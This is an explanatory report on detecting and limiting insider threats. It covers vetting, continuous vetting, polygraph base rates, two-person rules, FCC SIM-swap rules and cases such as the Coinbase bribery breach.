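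Hiring sites can screen tasks before workers see them. Mehta and Deshkumar applied seven simple rules to the 303 tasks, looking for signs of abuse such as requests to open accounts, shared passwords, or a very low price combined with many places. The rules flagged 52 tasks, 51 of which were abusive.

The rules would probably not perform as well elsewhere. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote them after reading and labelling the tasks, then tested them on the same tasks. They did not count obvious spam and test posts as false positives, and they confirmed two borderline tasks as abusive after the rules had flagged them. A fair test would use new tasks, and by then posters might have learned to word them more carefully. Even so, the site seems to have had no screening in its first weeks, and rules this simple would cost very little to run.

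Mehta and Deshkumar also suggest limiting how fast one account can post, requiring a person to approve risky tasks, and telling workers whether a task came through a software channel. They want the site to stop posters from closing a task without paying or formally rejecting the applicants. These measures would mainly protect workers and the targets of petty fraud. A recruiter who has already found a bank employee has no need to advertise the bribe on a public website, so the employee's bank is more likely than a hiring site to have a chance to stop the bribe.

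## Vetting, monitoring and reporting

An employer can vet people before hiring them, monitor them for warning signs while they work there, and ask them to report anyone who tries to recruit them. These three controls rely on different evidence and miss different people.

| Control | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Checks before hiring | Criminal records, false identities, invented careers | Problems that begin later |
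| Continuous vetting | New arrests and other recorded events | Anything that leaves no record, such as a conversation in a bar |
| Financial disclosure | Debts and unexplained wealth | Unpaid spies, small or hidden payments |
| Polygraph | Physical reactions that sometimes accompany lying | Liars who show no unusual reaction |
| Staff reports | Refused offers and colleagues' odd behaviour | Offers that people accept or keep quiet about |
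| Help in a crisis | Trouble that staff are willing to admit | Trouble they hide |

Most of these controls cover only current staff or people with clearances. Kevin Mallory was neither when a Chinese recruiter contacted him in 2017. Herbig finds that a growing share of American offenders held no clearance, so clearance checks could not have stopped them.

### North Korean workers with false identities

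Checks before hiring are most useful against planted insiders, because other spies usually decide to spy only after they have the job. North Korea probably runs the largest known scheme of this kind. Its workers use false identities to get remote jobs at foreign companies, and their wages help pay for the country's weapons programmes. They often do the work properly, according to The Hacker News' *North Korean Job Fraud Expands Beyond IT Into Healthcare and Sales* (2026), so a manager may have no complaints.

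One group of these workers applied to more than 1,100 companies between late 2024 and early 2025. PYMNTS's *Fake Employees Are Banks’ Newest Insider Threat* (2026) describes how two US residents helped place workers at more than 100 American companies, using the stolen identities of over 80 people. The scheme earned North Korea more than $5 million, or roughly $50,000 per company. A court sentenced the two in April 2026.

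The security company Huntress investigated three recent cases, and in all of them the employer had already hired the suspected North Koreans:

- An Australian healthcare company had three employees who kept connecting through services that hide a user's location. Two of their passports looked alike, and the electronic bills they had supplied as proof of address contained strange wording.
- At a financial firm, investigators found a device that let someone elsewhere control an employee's work computer. A few days later, somebody attached equipment that can feed false video into an online meeting.
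- A sales and marketing employee, hired 13 days earlier, seemed to be using the identity of a real person whose name and mugshot the police had put online after an arrest.

The Australian company had the suspicious documents when it hired the three workers, but nobody noticed the problem. In the third case, searching for the applicant's name online might have revealed a photograph of a different person. Huntress recommends such searches, along with background checks and calls to past employers.

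A background check is of little use when an applicant uses the identity of someone with a clean record, because it searches that person's record instead of the applicant's. The employer therefore has to confirm that the applicant is the person in the documents. One way would be to meet new remote staff in person before giving them a laptop, which a worker living abroad would find difficult to get round.

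### Continuous vetting in the United States

The US government used to reinvestigate its cleared staff every few years, so a new problem could go unnoticed for years. Since 2018 it has been moving to continuous vetting under a reform called Trusted Workforce 2.0. Software checks the records of everyone enrolled and raises an alert when it finds something new. Staff then decide whether the alert matters, and an investigator may follow it up.

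One source of alerts is Rap Back, an FBI service that reports arrests in real time (ClearanceJobs, *DCSA is Expanding Rap Back Enrollment Population*). In February, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which carries out about 95% of the government's background investigations, began extending Rap Back to more contractor staff (DCSA, 2026).

In May, DCSA (2026) announced that contractors' cleared staff would no longer need periodic reinvestigations, and at the end of June it stopped offering them to almost everyone. The presidential order that requires reinvestigations is still in force, but officials count enrolment in continuous vetting as compliance, according to *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*, an explainer on a job site.

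Enrolment is behind schedule for staff in "public trust" jobs, who could damage confidence in the government without harming national security. Agencies had enrolled only 54% of them by June 2026, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees the reform. All of them were supposed to be enrolled by September 2025. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports in *Federal Workforce* that the council says all national-security staff are enrolled.

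Enrolment had reached 78% of the whole workforce, and the council aims to complete it by September 2028. The council rated its own progress on managing risk "Poor".

More enrolment also means more alerts to investigate. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) reports that the number of alerts awaiting investigation rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter. An alert about an arrest is much less useful if the person keeps the same access for months before anyone investigates.

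The computer system meant to support the reform is also very late. In *Personnel Vetting*, Czyz (2026) told Congress on GAO's behalf that the Defense Department had expected to finish it in 2019 and now aims for 2027, but still has no reliable schedule. The department spent $2.4 billion on it and the older systems up to 2024, and expects to spend another $2.2 billion by 2031.

About 80% of new staff start work before their full investigation is complete, although this estimate rests on incomplete data. Agencies let them start after a quicker check of their forms, fingerprints and the most useful records. A planted insider with good forgeries might pass this check and have some access while the investigation continues.

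None of these figures measures how many spies continuous vetting has caught or deterred. Continuous vetting probably would not have helped much with João Roque, who met his recruiter in a bar. A tip led the FBI to Nathan Laatsch, the Defense Intelligence Agency employee who offered secrets to a foreign government.

### Screening at electricity companies

American electricity companies have much narrower duties. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes security standards for the power grid, which become binding once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. NERC's staff standard, *CIP-004-7*, covers people who can log in to important control systems or reach them unescorted. A company must confirm each person's identity and search seven years of criminal records, and repeat these checks at least every seven years. It decides how to judge the results.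 It must also make sure that contractors' staff have had the same checks.

If someone is convicted at a random point in the seven years between checks, the company will find out at the next check, three and a half years later on average. The standard doesn't require companies to look at debts, past jobs or foreign contacts, and it exempts companies whose systems could have only a low impact on the grid.

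Companies must also train these staff at least every 15 months. The nine required topics include recognising a cyber security incident, but not recognising an attempt to bribe or recruit staff. Adding this topic would cost little because companies already run the training.

In March 2026, FERC approved a replacement, CIP-004-8, in a package of 11 standards (FERC, 2026). The package is meant to let companies use virtualization, which means running several software-based computers on one physical machine, so it probably won't change staff screening much. It takes effect in 2028, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026).

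### Why an accurate test gives mostly false alarms

A hypothetical workforce of 1,000,000 people includes 100 hostile insiders. A test catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile insiders | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Other staff | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 people flagged are insiders, or about 1 in 112. If each case took one investigator a week, investigating everyone flagged would take about 220 investigators a full year. For half of the flags to be correct, the test could wrongly flag at most about one innocent person in 11,000.

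A second test of the same quality would help a great deal if its mistakes were unrelated to the first test's. Given only to the 10,089 people already flagged, it would flag 81 insiders and 100 innocent people, so about 45% of the remaining flags would be correct. But if both tests flag people for the same reason, such as having relatives abroad, the second will repeat many of the first one's mistakes.

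Repeating the test every year for ten years would flag about 96,000 innocent people at least once if each year's mistakes were unrelated. If the test made the same mistakes every time, it would flag the same 9,999 innocent people every year.

Real vetting systems produce alerts on this scale. Jamison (2026), in *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting*, reports that the Department of Homeland Security handled more than 500,000 alerts in one quarter and classed 2%, or more than 10,000, as high risk. High-risk alerts can concern many problems besides spying, so they are not all false alarms. But reviewers would have to find any that did concern a spy among thousands of others.

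### Polygraphs

A polygraph records physical reactions such as sweating and breathing while a person answers questions. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) reviewed the research on polygraph security screening and called the evidence "scanty and scientifically weak".

Polygraphs did better than chance in laboratory studies. The National Research Council reports a median accuracy index of 0.86 across 52 laboratory datasets. The index is the chance that a randomly chosen liar will get a more suspicious result than a randomly chosen truthful person, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

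A test with an index of 0.86 is far worse than the one in the previous example. An examiner can catch more liars by treating milder reactions as suspicious, but will then flag more truthful people. The table shows the results of using such a test on the same workforce, assuming that the scores of liars and truthful people follow bell curves of equal width.

| How the examiner sets the threshold | Insiders caught | Innocent people flagged |
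|---|---|---|
| To catch 90% of insiders | 90 of 100 | About 400,000 |
| To flag only 1% of innocent people | 21 of 100 | About 10,000 |

The first threshold casts suspicion on two-fifths of the workforce, and the second misses about four out of five insiders. The National Research Council explains that the number of errors depends on accuracy, the threshold and how common the offence is. Choosing a better threshold cannot make up for how rare spies are.

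Screening is also difficult because its questions are often general. A person who is asked about mishandling secrets may not know whether a minor lapse counts, and may feel dishonest while telling the truth. The National Research Council found no sign that any agency had clear, settled criteria for judging the answers.

A polygraph may still deter people who believe it works, or prompt them to admit something, but that would not make a suspicious result good evidence against someone who admits nothing.

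### Financial disclosure and help with debt

Some employers require staff in sensitive posts to declare their income, property and debts. Comparing these declarations with salaries might have raised questions about Aldrich Ames, who bought his house with cash, but it would not have exposed Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba out of conviction. Since many spies are never paid, disclosure is probably more useful for finding staff in financial trouble than payments from a recruiter.

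Staff will declare their debts honestly only if doing so doesn't end their careers. If the employer responds with help instead of suspension, most false alarms are still worthwhile, because the people flagged are in debt and the help is useful to them even if they would never have sold anything.

An employer can treat drinking problems, divorce and family illness in the same way. If it has to restrict someone's access temporarily, staff should know in advance how long this usually lasts and that they can return to their jobs.

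### What makes staff report an approach

No published experiment seems to compare ways of getting staff to report a recruiter. The evidence comes mainly from individual cases, which suggest some practical steps.

Staff should have someone they can call at any hour to report a recruitment attempt. The gang that tried to recruit the BBC's Joe Tidy turned on him before the Monday when he planned to consult security staff. The contact should also be outside the employee's department, because the employee's manager could be involved.

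Staff also need to know that they can report early mistakes without losing their jobs, as in the earlier blackmail example. An amnesty could cover anyone who comes forward before handing over restricted material, such as an employee who has written only a harmless trial report for a fake consultancy. The employer would give up very little by offering this, since it would not yet have lost anything important.

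Rewards for reporting are harder to get right, mainly because some people may invent or encourage an approach from a recruiter. The employer should therefore pay only after checking the story, and keep the sum modest. A $1,000 reward doesn't need to compete with a $50,000 bribe, because it is aimed at people who would refuse the bribe anyway but then keep quiet to avoid trouble.

Giving feedback on reports takes very little effort. An employee who reports a strange message and never hears back may conclude that nobody read the report, and not bother next time. Even when the police ask for secrecy, the security team can confirm that it received the report and acted on it.

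Employers could test these ideas by introducing them in some offices before others and comparing the number of reports. The US government's supplementary figures already separate continuous-vetting alerts that revealed something new from alerts about problems that the employee or someone else had already reported. If the share already reported fell, that might mean staff had become less willing to admit trouble.

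A report of a recruitment attempt usually comes with evidence, such as a message, a name or a phone number. Security staff can often check this evidence quickly, and it may lead them to a recruiter who has approached other people too, whereas a suspicious polygraph chart gives them only one employee to investigate.

### The costs of monitoring

Vetting delays people who have done nothing wrong. LaToya Coleman, a security director at the contractor MANTECH, told a government advisory committee in September 2026 that unresolved alerts had kept some employees from moving to new posts, Jamison reports. DCSA has had trouble contacting some of the people who trigger alerts, which presumably lengthens the delays.

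Vetting also creates files that would be useful to a recruiter. In 2015, two breaches at the US government's personnel office exposed information that included vetting files on more than 22 million people, according to Czyz. An investigator collects facts about someone's debts, relatives and past mistakes to judge how vulnerable they are. A foreign service could use the same facts to choose whom to approach, so an employer that records more about its staff can lose more in a single theft.

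False alarms may fall mainly on particular groups. If 10% of staff in the earlier example have close relatives abroad and receive half of the 9,999 false alarms, each of them is nine times as likely to be wrongly suspected as a colleague without such relatives. This is unfair to them, and an intelligence agency may lose people whose languages and knowledge of other countries it badly needs. Divided loyalties have been a common motive among American spies since 1990, so an agency can't ignore foreign ties altogether. But it can ask about a specific risk, such as a relative whom a hostile government could threaten, instead of treating a birthplace as a warning sign.

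Unfair suspicion can also create the grievance that an employer is trying to detect. In the example, the test catches 90 insiders and wrongly flags 9,999 people. If 1% of the wrongly flagged people became angry enough to harm their employer, the test would create about 100 new insiders, more than it caught. Nobody knows the true percentage, and it is probably much lower for a discreet records check than for a hostile interview or a suspension. An employer can reduce this risk by clearing people quickly, telling them when the inquiry is over and making sure it doesn't count against them later.

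## Limiting what one recruited employee can do

Vetting flags many innocent people and misses anyone who leaves no record. An employer can avoid part of this problem by limiting what any one employee can do. These limits work the same way whether the employee is driven by greed, grievance or blackmail. They also reduce the harm from honest mistakes and stolen passwords, so they are useful even if no recruiter contacts the staff.

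### Minimum access and separation of duties

Minimum access means employees can reach only what their jobs require. Companies tend not to maintain it, because employees accumulate permissions over the years and nobody reviews them. Help Net Security reports that Intel 471 calls this accumulation "permissions creep" and advises regular reviews.

Minimum access also reduces what a recruiter can gain from a bribe. In the earlier bribery examples, the lowest bribe any employee would accept was $25,360. If that employee's login could earn a criminal only $20,000, no bribe would suit both of them, even if the employer had done nothing to change anyone's honesty or pay. A smaller payoff would not deter a government that wants secrets rather than profit. It would also do less to protect against someone like João Roque of C&M Software, who helped thieves for about $2,700.

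Separation of duties gives different steps of a task to different people. One clerk might enter a supplier's bank details while another approves the payments. C&M Software's arrangements with its client banks lacked this separation, because C&M could generally both send a bank's payments and sign them. If each bank had kept the only copy of its signing key, the thieves would have needed help inside the banks too.

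### The arithmetic of the two-person rule

Under a two-person rule, two authorised people must act together before a sensitive action can proceed. Suppose that 1% of staff would cooperate with a recruiter. If two people decide independently, the chance that both would cooperate is:

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01%

If one employee in 100 would cooperate with a recruiter, independently of the others, both members of a randomly chosen pair would cooperate in only one case in 10,000. But a recruiter can look for a willing pair anywhere in the company, and in a department of 200 people there is about a 60% chance that at least two would cooperate. If employees can choose who approves their requests, those two can approve each other's. If software instead picks the approver at random from the department, a corrupt employee with one corrupt colleague has only a 0.5% chance of getting that colleague,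 and otherwise an honest person sees the request.

The recruiter also has to recruit both people before anybody reports an approach. At the earlier rates of 1% for acceptance and 5% for reporting, the chance of this is one in 36, compared with one in six for a single recruit.

All this assumes that the two people decide independently. If they don't, the chance that both cooperate is the first person's 1% multiplied by the chance that the second agrees once the first has.

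| Second approver | Chance of going along | Chance that both do |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger who decides independently | 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| A friend on the same shift | 10% | 1 in 1,000 |
| A colleague whom the first recruit tries to bring in | 30% | 1 in 333 |
| An honest colleague who signs half of all requests unread | 50% | 1 in 200 |
| Nobody, because the first person has both logins | 100% | 1 in 100 |

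The percentages for the friend, the colleague and the careless approver are invented. In this example, the careless approver weakens the rule more than the corruptible friend does, even without taking a bribe.

Sharing logins defeats limits on what one employee can do. Sophos, a security company, says Edward Snowden, the contractor who leaked NSA files in 2013, talked colleagues into giving him their credentials and used them to widen his access. Physical security keys make sharing harder, because an employee who lends one out can't log in without it. The phone company T-Mobile says nearly all its staff now log in with such keys, according to EconoTimes' *T-Mobile Reports More Than 99% Fewer Successful Customer SIM-Swap Attacks* (2026).

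### A laboratory test of paired decisions

Anti-corruption bodies often recommend that two officials make decisions together. In *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, Schikora (2011) tested this advice on 192 people in Munich after finding no theoretical analysis or data to support it.

In the experiment, a briber could offer an official up to 12 points, worth five cents each. An official who accepted received triple the amount and could then either do the briber a favour or keep the bribe and do nothing. The favour cost the official four points and earned the briber 16, but took 24 from outsiders, who were either other participants or a medical charity. The same people played together for ten rounds.

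In some sessions two officials had to agree to grant the favour, so either could veto it. If they disagreed twice, they could exchange messages for a minute, and if they still disagreed, the briber got nothing.

Single officials completed 25% of the possible corrupt deals. If two such officials had decided independently, the rate should have been about 6%. Pairs completed 47% when each member received the full bribe, and 42% when they split it. Schikora concludes that pairs were better at maximising their own earnings, which in this game meant returning favours so that the bribes kept coming. Pairs also responded more than single officials to large bribes.

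The experiment differs from a workplace in several ways. The participants earned about €14 on average, and nobody could report a colleague or go to prison. The two officials received the bribe together, whereas a bribed employee has to risk raising the subject with an approver who may know nothing about it. Some single officials may also have taken the money and cheated the briber, so the 25% does not measure honesty. The results are most relevant to two approvers who know each other well and deal with the same outsider repeatedly. Staff rotation, another common recommendation, would break up such pairs.

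Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019), in *Do two bribe less than one?*, put the second person on the briber's side instead. This made no difference when people played once but reduced bribes when they played repeatedly.

The best-known uses of the two-person rule, for nuclear weapons and bank vaults, seem to rest on engineering judgement. Unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon is so rare that nobody could measure the rule's effect by comparing sites with and without it. In banks, the rule offers little protection against hostage-taking like that in the Northern Bank robbery.

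### Two-person access at the NSA

After Snowden's leaks, the NSA's director, Keith Alexander, ordered two-person access, so that nobody could reach sensitive information without a colleague's approval. FCW's *Watchdog* (2017) reports that the agency planned 40 measures to control privileged access, and that Pentagon auditors who examined seven of them in 2016 found four fully or partly implemented. ExecutiveGov (2017) lists two-person access at machine rooms and data centres among those four.

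Two years later, however, the NSA's inspector general found that the agency had not properly implemented the rule in its data centres and equipment rooms, according to Nextgov's *NSA Hasn’t Implemented Post-Snowden Security Fixes, Audit Finds* (2018). Defense One (2019) reports that the problem remained in 2019.

The agency may have let the rule lapse after 2016, or the inspectors may have visited different rooms or applied a stricter standard. Either way, an organisation with a very strong reason to adopt the rule had not managed to apply it everywhere after six years.

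The NSA also fell short on minimum access. Schneier's *NSA Insider Security Post-Snowden* quotes press coverage of the 2016 audit, which found that the agency had not meaningfully reduced the number of people with privileged access or consistently locked its server racks.

### American rules on SIM swaps

Phone companies make a huge number of routine changes, almost all of them honest. A SIM swap uses the same procedure as a customer's request to move their number to a new phone. In November 2023 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American phone companies, adopted rules against SIM swaps. The table summarises its decisions (Federal Register, 2023).

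| Measure | Decision | FCC's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Staff who take customers' calls see no account data until the caller proves their identity | Required | Stops staff from helping impostors, deliberately or not |
| Notice to the customer before any SIM change | Required | Can reach the real customer |
| Free lock that blocks SIM changes | Required, if the customer asks for it | Protects people at high risk |
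| Approval by two employees for every change | Declined | Burdens honest customers, with uncertain benefit |
| 24-hour delay | Declined | Cuts off people with broken phones, even from emergency calls |
| Stricter background checks on staff who make changes | Declined | Could leave too few staff to make them |

The required measures mainly target people who pose as customers. They would also hinder a bribed employee, but only if software enforces them. Locks and notices offer little protection if the employee can remove the locks or stop the notices from going out.

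Companies must also keep records for three years, including the numbers of requests, failed requests and fraudulent changes. They do not have to record which employee made each change, although this would be one of the best ways to find an employee who had been bribed. The FCC encourages companies to collect more than the minimum.

The FCC's objection to two-person approval is reasonable if every SIM change would need it. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a company makes ten million SIM changes a year and a second employee spends two minutes checking each. That would take about 185 full-time staff. If software picked out the riskiest 5% of changes, about nine people could check them. The FCC allows companies to use two-person approval or a delay where they think the risk justifies it.

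The rules took more than three years to come into force. In July 2024 the FCC suspended all of them until the White House budget office had reviewed the paperwork they would create (TLP, *FCC Amends SIM Swapping/Port-Out Fraud Compliance Date*, 2024). On 17 November 2026 the FCC announced that the rules were in effect and that companies had to comply by 17 December (National Law Review, *FCC SIM Swap and Port-Out Fraud Compliance Deadline Set for Dec. 17*, 2026).

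T-Mobile claimed earlier that month that successful SIM swaps against its customers had fallen by more than 99% since 2022. It credited several measures, including identity checks and account locks, so the figure doesn't show which one worked. The claim rests on the company's internal data and does not separate swaps made by bribed employees from those made by deceived ones. Still, if it is even roughly right, a phone company can prevent most SIM swaps without a 24-hour delay for everyone.

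### Limits and delays

If one person can copy or spend only a limited amount each day, the loss cannot exceed that daily limit multiplied by the number of days before somebody notices.

Customers suing the outsourcing company TaskUs over the theft of Coinbase's customer data allege that one worker took up to 200 photographs of the data a day and had records of more than 10,000 customers on her phone, according to Cryptonews' *Coinbase Court Filing Alleges $500K Bribes at TaskUs* (2025). If each photograph showed one customer, copying 10,000 records at that rate would take 50 working days. With a limit of 40 records a day, she could have copied only 2,000 in that time. Setting the limit takes judgement because it depends on how many customers an honest worker serves. It may be better to let staff open an account only when its owner has asked for help.

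A delay gives people time to notice a problem before it does damage. Thieves robbed the bank BMP overnight with the help of Roque's login. If BMP had held large night-time payments until its staff arrived, they could have cancelled them all. But somebody at BMP would have had to review the waiting payments. BMP learned of the theft only from a bank that had received some of the money, and with a delay that bank would have had nothing to report.

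Delays cause the least trouble where honest users rarely need speed. Delaying large transfers overnight would rarely affect a small bank, but delaying SIM replacements would affect customers with broken phones, who need a new SIM the same day.

### What Coinbase changed

Coinbase revoked the access of the bribed support staff and planned an American support centre to reduce its reliance on outsourcing, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Coinbase Reveals Insider Bribery Scheme Led to Data Breach, Potential $400M Cost* (2025). In its notice to customers, Coinbase promised stronger controls and monitoring at all its support sites, more spending on detecting insiders, and simulated attacks to find weaknesses.

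Removing access quickly was not enough at Coinbase. According to a company filing quoted by CyberScoop, Coinbase's monitoring caught staff opening records without a business need in the months before the ransom demand, and the company dismissed them immediately. It later determined that these incidents were part of one campaign. The lawsuit alleges that two workers directed small groups of colleagues, many of whom did not know about the others, so the copying could continue after one person was caught. As at AT&T, finding one bribed employee was a reason to check other logins for the same activity.

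According to the lawsuit, the workers earned $200 a picture and at least $500,000 in all. But 10,000 pictures at that price would have cost the hackers $2 million, so the lawsuit's figures should be treated with some caution.

Coinbase had another insider case in December 2025, which Xakep's *Представители Coinbase подтвердили утечку данных некоторых пользователей* (2026) describes as unrelated to the first. A contractor improperly opened the records of about 30 customers, compared with more than 69,000 in the earlier theft. Coinbase's security team detected it, and the contractor lost the job, according to TechRadar's *Coinbase reveals insider breach did take place, customer info compromised* (2026). The new controls may explain the smaller number, but this case also involved one person instead of a group, and it is not known whether anyone had paid the contractor.

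### Records and the removal of access

A record of who did what is reliable only if the people it describes cannot alter it. The usual solution is to store a copy on a separate system that someone else controls. This practice is based on engineering judgement, but earlier cases show why it is useful to have any record at all. AT&T could trace its suspicious phone unlocks to particular logins, while Maroochy's sewerage system kept no log.

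Intel 471 advises companies to remove access as soon as someone leaves. This is harder with contractors, because the supplier learns of the departure first. If a supplier reports its leavers once a month, a contractor who leaves on a random day keeps their access for about two weeks on average. With daily reports, the average falls to half a day. Companies can also set contractors' access to expire automatically unless a manager renews it.

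Closing an account doesn't recover what a person has taken home, such as Vitek Boden's stolen equipment or Kevin Mallory's classified papers.

### Emergencies and gradual relaxation

A two-person rule can be dangerous when someone must act at once and the second approver is unavailable. Organisations can prepare an emergency procedure that lets one person act alone for a few hours at most, alerts others immediately and records every step. Its design again rests on judgement, but an employer can easily count how often staff use it. If a company has two real emergencies a year and staff use the procedure twice a week, it has in effect stopped applying the two-person rule.

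Controls also weaken because they slow staff down every day and staff almost never see the benefit. If one request in 100,000 is fraudulent, an approver who handles 100 requests a day, or 22,000 a year, will meet a fraudulent one about every four and a half years. After months of honest requests, signing without reading will seem harmless, and a manager under pressure to save money may ask why the company needs a second person.

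An employer can counter this by planting harmless test requests that an attentive approver should refuse. If one request in 500 is a test, the same approver will see one every five working days. The employer can use the share that approvers catch to measure how much protection the second signature provides. Learning this from real fraud would take years.
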